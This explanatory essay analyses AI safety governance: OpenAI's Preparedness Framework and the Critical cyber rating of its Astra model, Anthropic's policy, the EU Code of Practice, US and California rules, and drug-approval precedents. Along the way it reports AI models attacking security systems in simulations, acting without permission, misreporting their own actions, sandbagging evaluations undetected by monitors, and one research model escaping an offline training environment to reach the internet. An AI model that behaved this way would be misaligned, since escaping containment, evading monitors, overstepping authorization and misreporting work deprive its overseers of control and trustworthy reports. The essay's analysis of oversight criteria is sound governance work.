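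Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group considers these scores with any other evidence, such as doubts about a test's quality, and can ask for expert studies before it makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, separates the tests used to assess High biological capability from those for Critical, and lists others as informational. This separation is useful if the developer draws up the lists before it runs the tests, because it then can't move a bad result into the informational group.

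Using 2021 as the baseline makes the High threshold stricter than it may look. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with 2021 tools, 4% with the models already on the market, and 5% with a new model. The novice is five times as likely to succeed with the new model as with 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times as likely as with existing models. If the baseline moved with the market, every model in a long series could count as a small step. OpenAI does consider other companies' models later, when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

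The framework addresses the five decisions in the first section only in part. It specifies how severe the harm is but not how probable it may be. It describes the metric in general terms, specifies much of the test procedure, and makes clear what action follows when a model reaches High. OpenAI says it has pass marks, but its description of them contains no figures. A private pass mark can still stop a company from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results, but outsiders can't check the results against it. The advisory group can also reach a different conclusion from the one the score indicates.

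For biology, whether a model is High has also become less important, because OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk. The release decision for such a model depends on its safeguards. OpenAI's procedure is to list the ways the harm could happen, find safeguards for each, and choose how to measure each safeguard and what "efficacy threshold" it should meet. A Safeguards Report then sets out the evidence, the residual risk and the limitations. This is close to a safety case, and the efficacy thresholds are the numbers readers would most like to see. But the final standard, "sufficiently minimize", is unquantified, and the advisory group decides when it is "confident" that the safeguards meet it.

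### More flexibility at Anthropic, an early warning at Google

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specifies less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes its basic design as flexibility and "strong argument". Anthropic plans to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, covering its threat models, evidence and safeguards, and to maintain a roadmap of future safety work. Senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto big advances in capability.

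Mowshowitz calls this a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and he sees little in it that would force the company to do something it did not already think right. One advantage of the reports over a narrow pass mark is that they are supposed to cover a model's absolute risk, even when its marginal risk is small because competitors' models are just as dangerous. A developer that measured only marginal risk could pass its own test while total risk kept rising.

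Anthropic also lists what it thinks all developers should have to do, but doesn't promise to do all of it if others don't. Mowshowitz objects that if the list describes what safety requires of the industry, a company that does less is, by its own reasoning, not doing enough. A company could answer that some precautions do little good unless competitors take them too, but that argument is stronger for slowing down than for precautions such as protecting its own model from theft.

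Google has used a threshold that triggers before a model reaches the dangerous level. According to Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had crossed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. The ability in question was helping with high-impact attacks so much that their cost could fall tenfold or more. A tenfold drop in cost is easier to measure than "meaningful" help, although someone still has to estimate what an attack costs with and without the model. An early warning also provides a safety margin if the company uses the time to prepare.

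Anthropic also acted on incomplete evidence in May 2025. According to Newman and colleagues, it reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. The company did not consider its findings a major new risk, but it still applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, including measures against theft of the model and against universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics).

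### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to Astra

OpenAI first classified a model as Critical because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had published this wording 16 months before it had to apply it. It had not published a pass mark, so an evaluator would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

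When OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra on 7 August 2026, it extended its monitoring, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and let the rest continue, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down, and on 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

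OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While attempting this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

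OpenAI could not have chosen those 20 questions a year earlier, because the flaws were not yet public. This makes it hard to settle the whole test in advance. A developer could still set the rules beforehand, for example by committing to use the 20 most recent serious flaws in a named program and to treat a certain success rate as Critical.

The lack of a pass mark did little harm to the rating itself, because OpenAI's judgement went against its commercial interest. Its second judgement, announced in the same post, favoured release: it found Astra's safeguards good enough. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls for that level. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it was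 still describing the update as future work. OpenAI therefore decided what protection a Critical model needed when it already had one awaiting release.

Its main results on the safeguards and on Astra's behaviour compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance. Sol refused 59%.
- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
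- Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

These are large improvements, but they don't establish that a model is safe enough. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including automated classifiers and account monitoring, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the whole system protects against misuse. The absence of attacks in the simulations is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the number of tests. By the calculation in the previous section, 30 clean trials would support only the conclusion that the attack rate is below about 10%.

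Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user may change the context over a long conversation, or rephrase a request until the model complies. By then OpenAI had extended some of its monitoring across conversations, which addresses part of this problem, but the 91.5% figure doesn't reflect that monitoring.

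OpenAI's tests had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI, a government evaluator, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Both findings can be right because they come from different situations, so which model looks safer depends on the choice of test.

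### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on with a project without asking permission. It also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did.

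OpenAI later gave British MPs a somewhat different explanation. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes Tom Duff Gordon, the company's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who said that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment. Refusing harmful requests and reporting honestly on one's own work are different behaviours, and a company would test them differently. Duff Gordon may have been summarising for a general audience. Still, if OpenAI had published a criterion beforehand, MPs could have asked which part the model failed.

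OpenAI's explanations of this decision include no published pass mark, and there was less of a published threshold than in August. The framework does not track overstepping instructions or misreporting one's work as abilities, so neither has a High or Critical level. Both are relevant to its safeguards. A developer can argue that a capable model is safe because it follows instructions reliably or shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, though the framework does not specify how few signs would qualify.

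OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was worse than Sol on *monitorability*, the ease with which a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. The release therefore doesn't fit a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last. Such a rule would be easy to measure and would need no agreement on an acceptable level of risk, but the last model may not have been safe enough either, and the same rate of misbehaviour does more damage in a more capable model.

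OpenAI had defensible reasons to treat the two cases differently. The monitorability problem appeared mostly when testers asked for it, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra apparently misreported its work during ordinary tasks. But nobody outside the company could have predicted from the published criteria that one decline would be acceptable and the other would not.

Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and according to Mint the company had to choose between persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. A pass mark on unauthorised actions alone would favour a model that gives up early. To avoid this, a developer would need to state in advance how much usefulness it would sacrifice, or measure unauthorised actions per completed task.

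### The September guidelines for training

On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement-learning training. They cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. An inspector could check some of the guidelines directly, but others, such as the limit on test recognition, let each developer set the number. The following selection draws on The Indian Express and on *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

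| Guideline | What an inspector could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Block a run if the model recognises tests too often | The measured rate and the developer's limit | Where to set the limit |
| Monitor for misaligned actions with high recall | The share of known bad actions that the monitor catches | How high is high enough, and which actions to include |
| Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Whether the run paused | The time allowed, and which alerts are urgent |
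| Hide the model's reasoning from automated graders | Whether a grader can see it | Very little |
| Store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them | Whether the storage allows changes | Very little |
| Attack the test environments repeatedly to find gaps | Whether the attacks took place | How much searching is enough |
| Let each of several senior managers veto a run | Whether each has a veto | When to use it |

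The rule about graders exists because a model rewarded by a grader that reads its reasoning may learn to make that reasoning look innocent, which would make it less useful to monitors. The rule is among the easiest to verify, and it protects the evidence used to check several others.

If the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all be satisfied, any one of them can veto a run over a disputed measurement. OpenAI would also hold a run's managers accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives the managers a reason to care about the safety case, but it could also encourage them to prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

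### Staged reviews and the time needed to stop a model

By November OpenAI had extended the approach from training to the whole path to release. It now divides that path into research, internal deployment (use by its own employees) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies on isolation at first, then shifts to relying on alignment as the model gains access to real systems. The central test in each review is again a judgement, about whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. But the reviews start before internal deployment, which matters because a model that is never released can still do damage inside the company or escape from it.

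Isolation is easier to test than alignment. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. The natural pass mark is that no team succeeds. As with any red-teaming, failing to find a route does not prove that none exists, and a stronger model may find one.

The time taken to stop a model is perhaps the best example of a numerical criterion, and OpenAI has already had a real incident to check one against. In August it set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up concerning activity. If an alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September, according to Mint, an internal research model exploited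 a weakness in the internet's address system and reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

The alert came well within the target. If the escape to the internet counted as a breach of a critical boundary, as it presumably should, the stop came about two hours late. Outsiders can tell this only because OpenAI had published the 30-minute figure.

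OpenAI has since tightened the last step. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research workloads now have a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which probably made up nearly all of the delay in the September incident. A separate rule partly addresses this by automatically stopping a training job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For other problems, a more useful criterion would measure the time from the first harmful action until the model stops.

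OpenAI has also agreed on some claims for outsiders to examine. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts, six people from Apollo will spend four months on four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

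- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are proper safety-case claims, stated before the assessment, and any of them could turn out to be false. However, they have no pass marks, and the second depends heavily on what counts as a strong test. The fourth looks the most vulnerable, given what OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade its monitors when told to. If the fourth fails, the third is also weaker, because finding no attempts means little when the monitors could have missed them. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will publish its conclusions in two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential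 information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

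## How do governments and developers settle the criteria?

OpenAI wrote the criteria for GPT-6 Astra, kept the pass marks private and judged the results itself. Governments have begun to get involved, but they mostly ask developers to write down and defend their criteria, and rarely write any themselves. The European Union has gone furthest, with rules that describe what a developer's criterion must look like and a regulator that can challenge the result. The US federal government has its own threshold but keeps it secret. Britain has no threshold, and a parliamentary committee wants ministers to set one.

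### What the EU Code asks of a criterion

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly the large-scale harms that come with frontier capabilities. The Act leaves the method to a Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Most large developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has not, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way.

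Independent experts drafted the Code. According to a European Commission notice, the chairs of the drafting groups were appointed by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office says more than 1,400 stakeholders took part and submitted over 1,600 responses across three rounds of drafting. They included civil society groups and developers, so the companies that the Code covers helped to shape it.

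The rules on criteria are in Commitment 4 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. Under Measure 4.1, a developer defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- They describe what the model can do. The developer may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (how inclined it is to behave in some way) or an estimate of the risk.
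- They are measurable.
- At least one tier lies beyond what the model has reached.

A developer may use another kind of criterion where tiers don't suit the risk. It can't do so for the four risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

The last condition is demanding because a developer must describe the next level of danger before it has a model at that level. OpenAI's published 2025 framework has two levels for cyber capability, and Astra has reached the higher one, Critical. To satisfy Measure 4.1, OpenAI presumably has to define a level above Critical.

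A risk tier could be "measurable", as the Code requires, without having a pass mark. The Code lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and it has no list of approved tests. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, "meaningful" help to novices, could well count as measurable, since a developer can run a trial with novices and compare their results. But someone would still have to decide which results are meaningful.

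Once the tiers exist, the developer must explain how it will use them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the test and safeguards that fail, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a tier starts at 60% on a set of hacking tasks. If the developer expects better tools to add 5 points over the next six months, and outsiders have typically scored 7 points higher with its models than its own testers have, it should treat 48% as the limit. Points on a hacking test can't express the allowance for failing safeguards, so the developer needs a separate margin on its measure of those safeguards.

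Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Few documents specify so firmly what a developer must do after a failure. The rule's weakness is that the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

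The Code also sets deadlines. A developer must approve its framework internally, including the tiers, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the rules, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The developer must notify the Commission soon after it knows that the model will pass a training compute threshold, so the four-week deadline can fall during training. For a developer's first model, that will often be too early to choose a tier that suits the results. The developer can revise its tiers later if it logs what it changed and why.

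Before release, the developer also writes a Model Report, which is close to a safety case. The Code requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which are in effect its defeaters. The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release, but the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. The developer can release the model without the Office approving either version.

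### How far the AI Office can push back

The Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). Under Article 93 of the Act, those measures can include restricting or recalling a model. The Office can also issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), which the Act caps at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

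The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. These subjects relate more to the evidence for a safety case than to its criteria.

A developer could submit a tier that no model is likely to reach for years and declare everything below it acceptable. The Code contains no figure that such a tier would breach, but the Office can demand the justification, argue that the tier is not "appropriate" (the Code's word), and run its own tests on the model. It also helps the Office that the Code's signatories have agreed to interpret it in light of its purpose. But a dispute over what is appropriate could easily outlast the model's commercial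 life, and Martino Lena is largely right that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces.

The Office would be in a stronger position if it had its own tests. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February 2026 that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. If the Office runs the same test on every developer's model, it can at least see which developers' tiers differ from the rest.

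The European Commission may not have enough staff to do much evaluation or enforcement under the EU AI Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit, though they expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The procedure is also unfinished. The Commission has drafted a regulation on how its evaluations and enforcement proceedings will work, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, welcomed while recommending seven changes. Formal European standards may bring firmer definitions, but Farrell and Emborg (2024), in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, don't expect the standards before August 2027.

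### Who works out what the words mean

Until then, somebody has to interpret words like "appropriate" and "measurable". The main forum for this is the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI Rules*. The Office convenes it at least once a year. Members discuss new research and how to apply the Code. They may also comment on guidance, but the Office must still hold its formal public consultations.

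CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports, for example, that at the meeting on 17 July 2026 the Office explained how data on how people use a model can supplement tests done before release. Members also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which concern what a developer may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system.

This is a sensible way to handle questions the drafters didn't foresee, and it lets companies learn how the regulator reads a clause before they breach it. However, the members are the regulated companies and their regulator. The Office publishes the list of participants and has promised to register meetings, but an outsider who would object that a reading is too lenient may not learn of it until companies have adopted it. Meta is not a signatory, so it is not part of the arrangement.

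One of the European Commission's legal studies of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It bases its interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of each term, and ends with a checklist. A similar study of Measure 4.1 would be more useful, because a company's choice of risk tiers can decide whether it may release a model.

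Biology is a good example of what happens while terms remain loosely defined. The Centre for the Governance of AI's October 2026 paper, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, found that regulators struggle to compare developers' biological evaluations because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations also focus more on the standard public version of a model than on trusted-access programmes, which are open only to selected users. Outsiders can see little of how a company responds to a worrying result.

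Different baselines alone can confuse regulators. If one company measures uplift against 2021 tools and another against models already on the market, a regulator could think the first company's model is far more dangerous even when both help novices equally. GovAI wants developers to report uplift in a standard format and to tie each capability threshold to a named response. In June, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found that there was also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. GovAI belongs to the consortium developing tests for the AI Office, so it has some stake in how the Office measures these risks, but readers can check the finding by comparing two companies' reports.

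Martino Lena instead proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which a developer makes a value judgement that can be mistaken for a technical one. Each developer would have to state what it decided at each step and on what principle. OpenAI made one such judgement in its tests of GPT-6 Astra when it counted refusals to attempt a task as successes, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

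Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. If the limit is 50%, the treatment of refusals determines whether the model exceeds it. OpenAI made the cautious choice, counting refusals as successes, and disclosed it, but no rule required it to say that it had a choice.

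The taxonomy would not establish which choice is right. Martino Lena thinks fixed standards are too much to ask while the technology is changing this fast, and would instead have the Office look for companies that are consistent outliers. The taxonomy would cost little, and the Office could write a first version from public documents. It would do little about judgements that nobody has yet recognised as judgements, and a company could comply fully and still give a poor answer at every step.

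### Disclosure in California

California relies on disclosure even more than the EU does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set those thresholds.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, explains the reasoning. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

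This is a good argument for letting developers set criteria first, in the EU too. No legislature would have thought of testing Astra on 20 recent flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. But a company that writes its own criteria can choose ones it expects to meet. Publishing them puts pressure on the company only if readers can tell a strict threshold from a lax one, and GovAI's findings suggest that even specialists often can't.

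The Carnegie report lists the amount of detail in a framework among the early choices that will shape California's regime for years, and predicts that the state will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Detail is probably the most useful thing for the state to require. If a developer must publish a threshold but can keep the pass mark private, outsiders are no better off than they were with Astra.

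### A threshold that the public can't see

The federal government has taken almost the opposite approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed several agencies to design a review of frontier models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* sets out the steps:

1. A developer volunteers a model for evaluation.
2. Officials run a classified benchmark of its cyber capabilities.
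3. If the model crosses the threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model".
4. The government then gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

Trump's AI executive order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, and authorises no mandatory licensing (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models before release*). Officials finalised the framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model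 Licensing System*).

On paper, the executive order meets the demand for predefined criteria better than the EU Code does, because the threshold is supposed to exist before the test and the developer doesn't set it. Outsiders, however, can't tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently or have recently changed it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that secrecy has a purpose, because an adversary could use the benchmark to work out which exploits the government can detect. But developers without security clearance may not know what the threshold is, and the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

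De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that US export rules have for decades included public limits, such as the bit length of encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The equivalent for AI would be to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, but keep the test tasks secret. De Mooy would also set a maximum length for the review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Publishing the criteria seems workable, because an adversary learns very little from a statement that officials will review any model able to break into hardened systems unaided.

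Letting officials decide case by case has some advantages. They may have intelligence about attackers that no company has, and they can respond to dangers that written criteria didn't anticipate. A published threshold can also go out of date within months. But by De Mooy's account, officials operated for eight weeks in the summer of 2026 without published criteria or defined timelines. In that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI had to stage the release of GPT-5.6 over two weeks. Customers discovered without warning that they could lose an important supplier. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't design a model to meet them and has no basis for an appeal.

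### Limits set by ministers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put Britain's lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first on its list of gaps, and thinks ministers should supply them. The argument is that the acceptable level of danger is a political question, because someone has to weigh possible deaths against a technology's benefits, and people who build models have no special expertise in that. Ministers answer to the public that bears the risk, and a limit they set would apply to every company.

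Once the limit is set, any developer could claim to meet it by choosing convenient estimates of the number and competence of attackers. Ministers should therefore fix some of these estimates too, starting with the number of attempts a year. The AI Security Institute could then work out what test score the limit implies, though it can't compel a company to take the test.

### Testers that the industry pays for

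Other proposals give the testing to a body that is neither the developer nor a government agency. One version began on 29 September 2026, when the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes as voluntary. Each company is to run internal controls, have an internal team and then an external auditor check them, and report to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

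Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. One aim of the controls, according to the White House, is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The January standards will be useful if they turn that aim into a rate that an auditor can measure.

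Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models itself. Good testers are expensive, and AI companies can pay salaries that governments usually can't. A single body that ran the same tests on every model would also provide the comparability that GovAI found missing, and it could replace a test that was no longer useful faster than a legislature could. But the body might be reluctant to fail models from the companies that fund it. A compulsory levy would reduce that pressure, since a company whose model failed could not withdraw its money. Companies could still fill the committee that sets the pass marks, where leniency would do the most damage.

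Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, proposed that the government license several private verifiers and let developers choose among them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. A developer that met its verifier's standards would get some protection from lawsuits over harm involving its models. The government would supervise the verifiers and could withdraw their licences. Officials would need to recognise a competent tester but would not need to know how to test a frontier model themselves, and verifiers could compete to develop better tests.

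Verifiers could also compete to be lenient. A developer that can apply to five verifiers in turn gives an unsafe model extra chances to pass, as does one that can choose among five metrics. A licensing authority could limit this by making developers name their verifier before testing and disclose every rejection. The problems with the legal protection are harder to fix. When a verifier wrongly passes a model, the people harmed are less likely to be compensated, and the developer has less reason to look for dangers the verifier missed.

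### What a test would have to show to apply a harm limit

Testers need criteria to test against. Several laws and proposals contain numbers, nearly all of which concern the size of the harm.

| Document | Harm | How likely it must be | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | No release |
| RAISE Act, New York, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | No release |
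| SB 53, California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | The developer must assess the risk and publish its approach |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | More than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Imminent and foreseeable | The government may ask a federal judge to block the model |
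| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure | Safeguards before release |

To apply the limit in Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator would have to show three things: that the model can do some specific harmful thing, that an attacker or the model itself would get past the safeguards and do it soon, and that the result would exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. Tests can establish the first and part of the second, but the evaluator has to estimate the rest, including the number of casualties. One cause of harm listed in the draft bill is a model's escape from its developer's control. This happened at OpenAI on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, but the escape came nowhere near causing harm on the scale of the limit.

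The estimate of size is especially shaky because a few very large events account for much of the damage from cyberattacks. A common way to model such losses is

P(D > x) = (m / x)^α

where *D* is the damage from a successful attack, *m* is the smallest damage that counts, and α describes how quickly larger losses become rare. Take *m* as $1 million. If α is 1, one successful attack in 1,000 causes more than $1 billion in damage. If α is 0.7, about one in 126 does. There have been too few huge attacks to settle which value is right. If criminals carried out 20 successful attacks a year with the model's help, the first value would imply a billion-dollar attack every 50 years, and the second would imply one about every six years.

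The same formula suggests that the exact dollar figure in the law could matter far less than the probability, which the law leaves out. Lowering the limit from $1 billion to $500 million doubles the chance of exceeding it if α is 1, and raises it by a factor of about 1.6 if α is 0.7. But an "imminent" risk might mean a one-in-ten chance this year or one in 10,000, and a pass mark for safeguards based on the first would be 1,000 times looser than one based on the second.

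In the example, the chance of a billion-dollar attack in the first 30 days after release is about 0.16% with one value of α and 1.3% with the other. Two honest evaluators could accept the same test results but give a judge opposite advice. Under the draft bill, they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

A legislature could close some of this gap by stating a probability and a period, such as a chance of more than one in 1,000 a year that the model contributes to an event of the listed size. It would then have to decide whose estimates of attackers and losses to use. It could instead list test results that create a presumption. For example, a model that could carry out a complete simulated attack on a power grid's control system without human help would count as reaching the harm limit unless its developer showed that the safeguards would prevent such an attack. That rule would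 be cruder and would sometimes hold back a safe model, but an evaluator could apply it within 72 hours.

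## What happened in industries that agree criteria before approval?

In the US, Britain and the EU, an AI developer doesn't need a regulator to agree to its pass criteria before it tests a model. Drug companies, reactor designers and aircraft makers have agreed criteria with their regulators for decades, and those criteria have sometimes failed. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can count how many treatments succeeded before and after the rules tightened, and can follow patients for years to see whether a treatment that passed its test helped them.

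### How a drug company agrees a trial in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the country. Under a 1997 law, a company can ask the agency to agree, before a trial begins, that the trial's design could support approval. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the guidance on this procedure, tells the company to discuss the trial with the agency first and then submit the complete protocol, along with the questions it wants answered. The protocol should cover:

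- who can enter the trial, what dose they take, and what the comparison group gets instead
- the primary endpoint, which is the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded
- how statisticians will analyse the results, including any early looks at the data and any missing data
- how the company will limit the overall chance of a false positive if it has several endpoints

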